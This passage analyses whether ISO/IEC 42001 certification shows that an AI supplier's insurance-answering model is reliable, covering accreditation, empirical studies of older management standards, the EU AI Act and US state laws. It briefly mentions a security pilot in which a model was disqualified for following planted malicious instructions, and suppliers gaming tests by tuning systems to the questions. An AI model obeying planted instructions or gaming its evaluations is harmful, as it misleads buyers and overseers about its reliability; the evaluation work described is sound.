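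### Accreditation and the nineteen-month gap

Buyers need assurance that the company issuing a certificate is competent to do so. Accreditation is formal recognition of that competence. NABCB, for example, asks each applicant to show where its documents address every clause of the two standards, and then reviews the answers. Accreditation bodies also send assessors to watch auditors at work. On its page *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, the US body ANAB lists ISO/IEC 42006 and its own Accreditation Rule 59 among its requirements.

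ISO/IEC 42006 appeared on 7 July 2025, about nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001. Companies could obtain certificates in the meantime, as AWS did.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 already covered impartiality, competence, audits and decisions, so Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), a study by a consultancy, goes too far when it describes these as certificates with "no scheme behind them". IAF (2025), an international association of accreditation bodies, also reports that Canada's accreditation body, the Standards Council of Canada, used the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 to accredit its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001. The Council then moved that body to the published text and now assesses all new applicants against it.

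Dates for other early accreditations are less certain. Tesseract Academy reports that ANAB accredited the certification body Schellman in September 2024, that the Dutch body RvA accredited BSI in December 2024, and that BSI announced accreditation by the UK body UKAS in November 2025. On 10 March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that it had added ANAB's accreditation to those from UKAS and RvA, making it the first certification body to hold all three. The announcement confirms the UKAS and RvA accreditations but does not give their dates.

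Auditors who assessed companies for early certificates may not have had a year's experience working with AI, unless the accreditation body required it, but their audits may have been as thorough as later ones. A certificate issued in June 2025 can remain valid until June 2028, although the yearly audits should follow ISO/IEC 42006 once the certification body has adopted it. A certificate that lacks the version of the statement of applicability or the sentence on labelling probably predates ISO/IEC 42006 or comes from a body that does not follow it.

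Even with both standards in place, auditors have much to interpret. One lesson IAF reports from the Canadian programme is that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general". In higher-risk settings it should be paired with schemes for particular sectors or applications that add testable criteria and sampling rules, as certification programmes for food safety and forestry products do. A scheme for insurers might set a maximum error rate for answers about cover, so auditors would no longer have to argue about Firm B.

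### What a buyer can check

The insurer can check most of the supplier's claim without any knowledge of AI. It should begin with the certificate itself, not a logo on a website, and take these steps:

1. **Confirm the certificate.** The insurer should send the certificate's number to the certification body and ask whether it is still valid. Certification bodies must give the status, standard, scope and location of a certified client on request, except in rare cases where the client has asked for limits, for example for security reasons.
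2. **Compare the scope with the purchase.** The scope should cover the language model that the insurer buys and the part of the supplier that maintains it.
3. **Check the accreditation.** The insurer should ask which accreditation body accredited the certification body for ISO/IEC 42001 and on what date, then compare that date with the date of the certificate. Accreditation for ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 does not carry over.
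4. **Read the exclusions.** The insurer needs the version of the statement of applicability that the certificate names, or at least a list of the controls that the supplier excluded.

Public registers are of limited help to buyers. Tesseract Academy searched the UKAS register in August 2026 and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001 in more than 9,000 records, despite BSI's accreditation, so a missing entry there is weak evidence against a supplier. It also found that IAF CertSearch does not let users list certificates by certification body, so a buyer needs the certificate number. The insurer can ask the certification body for its accreditation schedule, which lists what it may certify, and confirm the schedule with the accreditation body.

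The certification body must keep information about its clients confidential unless they consent, so the insurer has to ask the supplier for the statement of applicability and the audit report, preferably before signing the contract. The most useful parts of the audit report are the nonconformities and what the supplier did about them. A supplier in Firm A's position would have to reveal its 4%, which may be why some suppliers offer only the certificate.

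After signing, the insurer can also complain to the certification body. If the supplier replaced the model without notice and then ignored the insurer's reports of wrong answers, the body would have to consider the effectiveness of the certified management system and refer any valid complaint to the supplier. It may also audit the supplier at short notice. The insurer would have a stronger case with its own graded answers from before and after the change, because the certification body is unlikely to have any.

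## Whether a certificate is evidence of reliable output

Suppose the supplier's certificate is genuine, accredited and in date, and its scope covers the language model that the insurer buys. To conclude from it that at most 1% of answers will be wrong, the insurer has to accept four premises:

1. The certificate shows that the supplier's management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001.
2. A management system that conforms has controls that operate in practice.
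3. Controls that operate reduce the number of wrong answers.
4. The wrong answers that remain are few enough for the insurer's use.

If one of them fails, the supplier's system may still be good, but the certificate gives the insurer little reason to think so.

### Whether the certificate shows conformity

The supplier chooses its certification body and pays the fee. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution for the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year field experiment on the effects of this arrangement. About half of the 473 plants kept hiring their own auditors. The rest were assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and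 other engineers repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors hired by the plants reported many readings just below the legal limit, although the true values were typically higher. For particulate matter, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Because plants were assigned to the new arrangement at random, differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment and how much from the repeat measurements.

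Certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 work under stricter rules than the Gujarat auditors did. People who did not carry out the audit decide whether to grant the certificate, and an accreditation body can withdraw its recognition of the certification body. Auditors also have less reason to falsify results. In Gujarat, a reading above the legal limit could get a plant into trouble, whereas an AI supplier that misses a limit it set itself can probably pass an honest audit by recording the result and acting on it. An auditor who wants to keep a client therefore has little need to invent an error rate, and is more likely to accept a weak risk assessment or overlook a missing record.

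The insurer can therefore reasonably accept the first premise for an accredited certificate, partly because conformity demands so little of the answers themselves.

A valid certificate is also weaker evidence if certificates are never revoked. South Korea runs a certification scheme for information security and personal data called ISMS-P, which the law firm Shin & Kim describes as modelled on ISO/IEC 27001. In December 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reported that 27 of the 263 certified companies, about 10%, had suffered data breaches and that the authorities had never revoked a certificate. This record suggests that the threat of losing the certificate did little to keep companies careful, although a breach does not prove that a company broke the scheme's rules, and the report gives no breach rate for companies without certificates.

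### Whether conforming systems have controls that operate

In *Your AI Governance Certification Doesn't Mean Your AI Is Safe*, Hossain (2026) gives the example of a building with a fire safety certificate on the wall and a disconnected alarm. Hossain sells a governance framework that builds on ISO/IEC 42001, and so has a commercial interest in the argument. But something similar has happened with a medical product.

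Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. European law required an outside body to assess its quality system, and PIP used the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. The approved design specified medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone, which the French authorities discovered in 2010. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant inspected.

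Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for damages. She argued that it would have learned from delivery notes and invoices that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the auditor's duties were. In February 2017, the court ruled that an auditing body had no general duty under the directive on medical devices to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. However, if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court added that the body's work was meant to protect patients, and that national law determined when they could claim compensation from it.

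Defenders of certification can fairly reply that PIP deceived its auditors and that few audits would withstand a determined fraud. But an audit could also miss a problem at the insurer's supplier without any fraud. The supplier might have a rule that staff test every new model version and good records of the four versions they tested, but no record of a fifth that an engineer released to fix an outage. An auditor who samples the four records would find nothing wrong.

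The ruling concerned a specific directive, which the EU has since replaced, so it does not bind certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001. The insurer can still use the ruling's reasoning that evidence of a faulty product can change what an auditor has to examine. If the insurer grades answers, it can send the errors it finds to the certification body with its complaint.

Researchers call it "decoupling" when an organisation obtains a certificate for legitimacy but does not fully implement the standard. A 2011 study compared facilities with and without certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and measured how well the certified ones had implemented it. Those that had implemented it well had significantly better environmental performance than uncertified facilities, but those that had implemented it poorly did not, and neither did certified facilities as a whole. Good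 and poor implementers hold the same certificate, so a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell them apart.

ISO/IEC 42001 addresses this objection by requiring the supplier to monitor whether its controls work, and the second stage of the audit is supposed to check practice as well as documents. Whether that is enough depends on how auditors spend their time. South Korea's government decided that its own information security certification scheme relied too heavily on documents. The Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Overhaul of Information Security Certification Program* describes a shift to continuous on-site inspection. According to Shin & Kim, assessors will watch live demonstrations, look for vulnerabilities and carry out penetration tests, in which they try to break into systems. Companies with the greatest public impact, such as telecoms operators, will face the strictest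 requirements.

A comparable audit of the insurer's service would include a live demonstration. The auditor could submit a question about a disputed claim and check whether the system passes it to a human adviser. One question can reveal a control that does not work at all, but it gives little information about one that works only 60% of the time.

### Whether controls that operate reduce errors

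If certified companies make fewer errors than others, there are two possible explanations. Certification may have improved them, or better companies may be more likely to seek certification. Researchers call the second explanation selection. An invented example with two groups of suppliers shows how to separate the two:

| Group | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers two years later |
|---|---|---|
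| Suppliers that obtained a certificate in between | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Suppliers that never did | 3.0% | 2.8% |

After two years the certified suppliers are 1.3 percentage points better than the others, but they were already 1.0 point better before any of them had a certificate. The certified group improved by 0.5 points and the other group by 0.2, so at most 0.3 points are due to certification. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved equally without certification, which may be false if the certified suppliers hired better engineers in the same year.

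The insurer can use certification to choose a supplier even if the difference comes from selection, because it only needs certified suppliers to be better on average. If it is considering getting certified itself to reduce wrong answers, only the 0.3 points are relevant.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 California companies, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, with similar companies that did not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment, payroll and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

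None of these outcomes measures how often products are defective. Adopters may have sold more because their products improved, or because some customers buy only from certified companies. Quality Digest (2011), a trade magazine, cites an earlier version of the study as compelling evidence for management-system standards and accredited certification. The study is good evidence that certification is associated with commercial success, but it does not measure errors, which are what the insurer wants to know about.

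Research on OHSAS 18001, the occupational health and safety standard that ISO 45001 has replaced, comes closer to the insurer's question because it measures failures. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer cases of injury and illness than comparable ones. The study then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared their changes over time. It estimates that certification reduced total cases by 20% and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

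This is the best evidence for the third premise. The injury data did not come from the certification bodies, and the design separates selection from improvement. However, matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe, and a new safety-minded manager might both seek a certificate and reduce injuries in other ways.

Other data on the same standard are less favourable. A follow-up that compared adopters with 12,297 uncertified workplaces found that adopters already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification. Three years after certification, their risk was 15% lower, which is almost the same difference. They may have been safer all along, or they may have improved while preparing for the audit. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, certification was only loosely related to accident rates, and certificates were more common in industries with more accidents.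 Certification can therefore also attract less safe companies, since those with the most serious problems have the most reason to seek help or reassure their customers. The same could happen with AI if suppliers seek a certificate after an embarrassing failure.

**ISO 14001.** Results for the environmental standard are mixed even apart from decoupling. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 66 Swedish manufacturers with an environmental management system and 50 without one over 12 years. The researchers accounted for improvements that firms had made before adopting the standard and found no statistically significant differences in six areas of environmental performance. With so few firms, they could have missed a modest effect. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016), in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, studied toxic releases from US plants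 that make transport equipment and reported a significant reduction for the top 10% of polluters. If the benefit is concentrated among the heaviest polluters, an average over all plants can hide it. A supplier with many errors may likewise gain more from a management system than one whose error rate is already close to 1%.

ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is the older standard closest in structure to ISO/IEC 42001, but research on it seldom measures breaches directly. In *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026) review earlier work and find that it deals mainly with companies' motives for certification and the obstacles they face. A few studies look at share prices, with mixed results. One study of 111 announcements found that shares rose when companies announced certification, while two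 smaller studies found no effect. Malliouris and Simpson, in *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), found negative returns. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so they are a poor substitute for counting breaches.

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) summarises an analysis that does concern technical security, at the companies that operate Norway's electricity grid. The analysis predicts that certification has a significant positive effect on small operators and a negative one on large operators, while its result for medium-sized operators is inconclusive. Small operators may have had little organised security before they adopted the standard, which would explain why they benefit more. Pandey's thesis compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major data breaches. The sample can help identify which controls failed, but it cannot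 show how often certified organisations suffer breaches, because it includes only breaches.

The evidence about the controls themselves is better. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used an official survey sent to 2,500 Israeli businesses, 81% of which replied. Firms reported which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had had to handle a cyber attack in the past year. In a simple comparison, firms with more measures appeared to have more attacks. The researchers attribute this to many firms adding measures after an attack and to attractive targets protecting themselves more.

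To get around the problem, they looked at 993 firms that knew of the government's 2017 guidance on cyber security. The 384 that had fully implemented it used 15.8 of the 20 measures on average, and 42% had an incident. The other 609 used 14.7 measures on average, and 49% had an incident. The researchers treated full implementation of the guidance as an outside influence on the number of measures and used it to estimate how the measures affect the probability of an incident. For large firms that use e-commerce and cloud services, which are at greatest risk, they estimate that adopting all six basic measures, such as two-factor authentication and regular updates, reduces that probability from 80% to 42%.

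The effect is large, but it comes from a statistical model, and the two groups in the survey differed by only about one measure and seven percentage points. Firms that follow government guidance in full may also be more careful in ways the survey did not ask about. "Incident" included attempted attacks that the firm had to handle, so the result is not a breach rate. The result still supports the third premise for controls that address a known cause of failure. The insurer can likewise expect fewer wrong answers from a rule that nobody may release a new policy wording until the system has it. It has less reason to expect this from staff training on the AI policy, although the standard counts both as controls.

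No published study appears to compare the error rates of AI systems from organisations with and without ISO/IEC 42001 certification, or from the same organisations before and after certification. The standard dates from December 2023, and companies rarely publish error rates. Such a study would also be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.8%, researchers would need about 35,000 graded answers in each group, and more to allow for differences between suppliers.

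Until such a study exists, the case for the third premise depends on an analogy with older standards. But a management system improves by correcting failures that somebody notices, and wrong answers are easier to miss than workplace injuries. Employers in the United States have to keep records of serious injuries, whereas a policyholder wrongly told that her burst pipe is not covered may never complain. A supplier that grades its answers can learn from such errors much as a factory learns from accidents, but one that waits for complaints will miss most of them. The certificate does not show whether a supplier grades its answers or waits for complaints.

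### Whether the remaining errors are tolerable

If certification reduced wrong answers by 20%, the effect that Viswanathan and colleagues estimate for injuries, a supplier with an error rate of 1.2% would improve to 0.96% and meet the insurer's limit. A supplier at 4% would improve to 3.2%, which would still mean 640 wrong answers a month. Even if the effect were proven, the insurer could not tell from a certificate whether a supplier's error rate was low enough, because the certificate does not include the rate before certification.

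The supplier also chooses its own target. In the earlier comparison of three firms, the one that tolerated 20% wrong answers could probably be certified, while the one with the best system probably could not. Even a strict target can mislead the insurer if it covers all of the supplier's customers together. Suppose the supplier serves ten insurers that each ask the same number of questions. If nine get 0.7% wrong answers and the tenth gets 3.5%, the overall rate is 0.98%. The supplier has met a 1% target, but the tenth insurer has more than three times as many errors as it can accept.

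Defenders can reply that the standard does not let a supplier ignore its customers. Clause 4.2 requires the supplier to determine the relevant requirements of interested parties and which of these the management system will address. If the insurer writes "at most 1% wrong answers to this insurer's policyholders" into the contract and the supplier adopts that as an AI objective, the supplier has to monitor it and keep evidence of the results, and its auditors should look at both.

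This reply is convincing, but it depends on the contract, not the certificate. A supplier certified before it met the insurer cannot have had the insurer's limit among its objectives. A certificate supports this premise the least of the four.

### The case for certifying a process

The weaknesses of the four-premise argument do not show that ISO/IEC should have written a different kind of standard. Defenders of the standard have three good arguments for certifying how an organisation works instead of what its AI system produces.

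The first is the speed of change. A laboratory can test a bicycle helmet and rely on the factory to make the next one the same way, but the insurer's supplier may replace its model several times a year, and the insurer also changes its policy wordings. A product certificate based on one version of the model would be out of date once the supplier replaced it. A process can keep up with changes if it requires every new version to pass a test.

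Critics can use this argument against certificates, because auditors normally visit once a year. A certificate is therefore no more current than an annual test, while the insurer can put 1,000 questions to a new model within a day and grade the answers within a week. The argument from speed supports frequent testing well, but it gives much weaker support for relying on a certificate that does not report the test results.

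The second argument is that no test covers everything. The insurer's release test missed the errors about optional extras, which were found only because staff also graded live answers. A standard that consisted only of a test would not have required that grading or the corrections that followed. The Pacific Institute, a California research organisation, spent two years investigating ISO 14001 and related standards. Its report, *Managing a Better Environment* (2000), similarly calls ISO 14001 potentially an excellent tool for managing environmental impacts if organisations implement it conscientiously.

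The third argument is that one error rate cannot suit an insurer, a hospital and a company that recommends films. IAF, the association of accreditation bodies, would leave testable criteria to sector schemes. Even Hossain accepts that neutrality about methods is appropriate for a standard that covers "everything from a hospital to a hedge fund".

Some defenders go further and treat the certificate as a sign of good results. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude from their data that OHSAS 18001 certification is a credible indicator of better safety on average, and they expect the same of ISO 45001. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* draws on the same research to argue that the certificate indicates superior performance whether safer workplaces are more likely to get certified or certification makes them safer. Bureau Veritas sells certification,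 but its reasoning is correct for a buyer choosing between workplaces. For AI systems, the argument still lacks evidence that certified suppliers make fewer errors on average.

### The case against relying on it

The critics mainly object that an organisation can choose an easy target and then satisfy the auditor with documents. The Pacific Institute sees promise in ISO 14001, but warns that it could be counter-productive if organisations implement it without transparency and accountability, and notes that it was not designed as an instrument of public policy. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could be counter-productive for the insurer in a similar way. If the insurer accepts the certificate in place of test results, the supplier has less reason to produce any, and the insurer may end up knowing less than it would have without the certificate.

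SC 42, the subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, came close to this view in a 2024 draft report on benchmarking, where it said that management-system standards cannot produce trustworthy products by themselves. The AIQI Consortium is more neutral, noting that such standards focus on an organisation's practices, while the EU AI Act focuses on individual AI systems and emphasises product safety.

Hossain argues that a supplier could rate its risks red, amber or green on a spreadsheet and still pass the audit. The format would probably be acceptable, because the standard does not prescribe a method. But the ratings would have to be consistent, valid and comparable, so a careless spreadsheet should fail. Hossain also cites a clause 8.5 on human oversight, although clause 8 ends at 8.4. The article describes an unnamed bank whose automated debt-collection system distressed a customer who had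 disclosed a mental health problem. According to Hossain, the bank had a certificate and a policy on human oversight, but the system had no way to alert a supervisor. Nobody outside the bank can check this account, though the failure is plausible and a live demonstration might have exposed it.

Critics are right that documents can take the place of results, as the ISO 14001 comparison shows. But they sometimes overlook that suppliers can also manipulate tests, by choosing easy questions, repeating the test until the system passes, or tuning the system to the questions. An audit of how the supplier tests is one of the few ways for outsiders to discover this.

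### How far a certificate should change a buyer's mind

Economists describe a certificate as a signal, which is informative if good companies find it easier or more worthwhile to obtain than bad ones. Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind analysed 128 countries and concluded that organisations may use ISO/IEC 27001 certificates as signals, especially where regulation is less strict. Cost alone does not make the signal informative. According to the research that Özmen and colleagues review, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000. That may put off companies that are not serious about security, but it also puts off small companies with good systems and little money.

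A supplier with a 4% error rate pays roughly the same for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit as one with a 0.5% error rate. The certificate can still distinguish organised suppliers from disorganised ones, and organised suppliers may well make fewer errors.

Suppose half of all suppliers would stay within 1% on the insurer's questions, and 60% of these hold a certificate, compared with 40% of the others. Out of 100 suppliers, 50 would be certified, and 30 of those would stay within 1%. A certificate would therefore raise the insurer's confidence in a supplier from 50% to 60%. If both groups were equally likely to hold a certificate, the insurer's confidence would not change. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

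The insurer's release test distinguishes between suppliers much more clearly. If the questions are representative and the graders are accurate, a system with a true error rate of 0.5% passes about 44% of the time, while one with a rate of 1.5% passes less than once in 1,000 attempts.

*Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (Quintino, Moura and Calegário, 2026) gives the certificate a similarly small role in a scoring model for companies choosing a language model for software development. One of the five weighted categories, "operational maturity", makes up 15% of the score and covers a provider's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, service commitments and published history of security flaws. If these three count equally, the certificate can change the total by at most 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

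Their model also sets minimum conditions that a high score cannot offset. In a pilot with 20 security scenarios, one of two language models scored 7.13 overall but was disqualified solely because it followed malicious instructions that the testers had planted. The researchers chose the weights, including the 15%, by their own judgement, and independent experts have not yet checked them.

The insurer could do the same by requiring suppliers to meet its 1% limit and counting the certificate only among those that do. If two suppliers pass the test at a similar price, and only one has a certificate and will show its audit report, the insurer can sensibly prefer that one, because it will probably be easier to learn about model changes and get errors corrected.

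## Laws and schemes that ask for tested performance

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation decide whether to set an accuracy target, but the EU AI Act requires certain AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act borrows its approach from European product-safety rules. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, AI systems will need a conformity assessment based on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal.

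Several voluntary schemes combine an audit with technical tests. The insurer could ask its supplier to join one, but would first have to find out what the tests measure.

### Accuracy, quality management and use under the EU AI Act

The Act's most detailed rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Three of its articles cover largely the same topics as ISO/IEC 42001, but they distinguish the system from the organisations around it.

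| Article | Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The AI system | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life |
| 17 | The provider's quality management system | Written policies and procedures, including tests before, during and after development and how often they take place |
| 26 | The deployer's use of the system | Use according to the instructions, competent human oversight, monitoring, logs and reports of serious incidents |

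Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use, though it sets no error rate. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require this declaration. Suppose a provider sells a system that assesses life insurance applicants and declares that it places 97% of them in the right risk group. An insurer that gets 91% on its own applicants can compare the two figures and ask the provider to explain the difference. The provider can choose any metric appropriate to the system's purpose, so the declared figure may not be the one the insurer cares about most.

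Article 17 is the closest of the three to ISO/IEC 42001. A provider with excellent test procedures could meet Article 17 and still break Article 15 by selling a system that its tests show is not accurate enough for its purpose.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, but it does not tell them to measure an error rate. How much they measure therefore depends partly on what the provider wrote. If the instructions recommend grading a sample of outputs every month, a deployer that never does so will find it hard to show that it followed them. Banks and insurers can fulfil this monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

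None of this is likely to apply to the insurer's 20,000 monthly answers, even if the insurer sells policies in the EU. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not answering questions about household cover. If the insurer started using the bought-in model to price life insurance, it would be using a high-risk system. It could also become the system's provider under the Act, because a company takes on that role when it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

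The Act places lighter demands on the answering service as it stands. Policyholders must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Data Protection Report (2026) describes this duty as slightly changed but still applicable. Neither rule caps the share of answers that may be wrong, so the insurer's 1% limit remains its own choice, subject to consumer and insurance law.

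### Who tests a high-risk system

To show that a high-risk system complies, a provider can use internal control or an assessment by a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a member state has designated. For most uses in Annex III, the Act prescribes internal control, so the provider tests its own system, documents the results and declares that the system complies. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can examine the documents later.

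Providers also need to know what to test. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, break the Act's requirements down into activities that an assessor can carry out. They separate controls, such as procedures and documents, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. For human oversight, all seven activities they list are controls. For robustness and safety under Article 15, five of the seven are tests:

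- Stress testing exposes the system to extreme loads and unusual cases.
- Drift detection looks for changes in the data and how the system behaves under them.
- Chaos engineering introduces faults on purpose in conditions close to real use.
- Red teaming searches for weaknesses by attacking the system.
- Model calibration checks whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

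The other two activities are controls: spare components that take over after a failure, and a way to hand control to a person.

Calibration is the only one of the seven listed under accuracy, and it would not show whether the insurer meets its limit. A system that states 95% confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it would give the insurer's policyholders 1,000 wrong answers a month. Buscemi and colleagues present their list as a starting point that assessors can extend, and the first thing for the insurer to add would be a count of wrong answers.

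### The new application dates

In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act; market surveillance authorities gain their enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems embedded in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |

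Enforcement may start later in some countries because, according to Data Protection Report, it can begin in practice only once a member state has set up its market surveillance authority.

Late standards were one reason for the postponement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025. The new regulation states that the delays, together with slow preparations in the member states, made compliance more burdensome than expected.

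Providers that wait for the standards therefore have more time to comply, but deployers benefit from Article 15 later. Until December 2027, a company that buys a system for screening job applicants cannot rely on the Act to make the provider declare the system's accuracy, though the company can still require this by contract.

### Why EN ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity

Unlike other standards, a harmonised standard gives systems that comply with it a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof, because a public authority then has to show that the system does not conform.

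By October 2026, the Official Journal had cited only one standard for high-risk AI systems, EN 18286 on quality management. If an authority questions a provider that follows EN 18286, the authority must show where the provider's quality management falls short. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 is also a European standard, but it does not have this effect because the Journal had not cited it. A provider with only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to make its own case for meeting Article 17 of the EU AI Act. The certificate and its supporting records can help, since the two sets of requirements overlap, but the authority doesn't have to accept them as sufficient.

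Besides lacking the citation, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation, not for an AI system. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* describes a presumption of conformity for AI systems developed in accordance with the harmonised standards. Buscemi and colleagues describe ISO/IEC 42001 as process-oriented and without verification procedures specific to the Act.

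The Act and ISO/IEC 42001 also define risk differently. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad and can concern the organisation's own goals. The chance that the supplier loses its largest customer is therefore a risk under the ISO definition, but it falls outside the risk management that the Act requires for a high-risk system.

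A careful supplier could still run one process that satisfies both, but it could not demonstrate this with the certificate alone.

### EN 18286 and the missing accuracy standard

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard specifies how organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector, define, implement and maintain a quality management system. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the standard is meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and that it uses "quality" to mean compliance. Under EN 18286, an organisation has to arrange its work so that its systems meet the law as well as its own policies.

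However, EN 18286 is a standard for how an organisation works. The first harmonised standard under the Act therefore supports Article 17. Article 15, which requires systems to be accurate, has no harmonised standard yet. EN 18286 also offers little to a company that only deploys AI, because Article 17 places no duties on deployers.

| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | AI management system | Published; no presumption of conformity |
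| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management system for providers | Adopted 12 July 2026; harmonised since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent to CEN members for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent for comment on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent for comment on 7 May 2026 |

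The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The dates for the drafts come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and from CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

The insurer would care most about the accuracy standard, which seems to be among the furthest behind. Work on it as a separate part began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. The drafters can build on the wider framework, since StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, lists accuracy and robustness among its subjects.

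The timeline of EN 18286 roughly indicates how long the remaining standards may take. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), dates from October 2025, and the Official Journal cited the finished standard a year later. At that pace, the accuracy draft would have to go out for comment by about the end of 2026 to be ready when the rules for Annex III apply in December 2027.

The finished standard is unlikely to contain a figure like the insurer's 1%. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, and no single error rate would suit every sector. The standard could still specify how a provider should choose a metric, measure it and report the uncertainty. Deployers could then compare providers' declared figures, which is difficult if each provider uses its own method.

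Buyers may also come across European AI standards that have no legal effect under the Act. The responsible committee has published 18 standards and other documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. These include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. A supplier that advertises compliance with "the European AI standards" should be able to name the standard and the article of the Act it supports.

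The language model itself falls under a separate chapter of the Act, on general-purpose models. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards on these models, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission instead points providers to a code of practice, which can help them comply but gives no presumption of conformity. A supplier's signature on the code does not show how often its model misstates an insurance policy.

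### State laws in the United States

Some US states have treated compliance with a recognised framework as part of a legal defence. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI protected a company that discovered and corrected a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, if the company also complied with ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or an equivalent. A deployer could also use these frameworks to show that its risk management programme was reasonable.

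Colorado's legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 to leave time for changes. A company that wants to use the defence therefore needs to check that the current text still includes it, and older compliance guides are a poor source for this.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation in an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Act does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard is a strong candidate. A court could still want to see more than the certificate. The company would have to show that it was following the framework when it found the violation, which might be two years after the initial audit.

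In Texas, a company can also qualify for the defence by discovering the problem through testing, including red teaming, even if it has not adopted a framework. This gives a small deployer that must choose between paying for an audit and paying for tests a reason to start with the tests.

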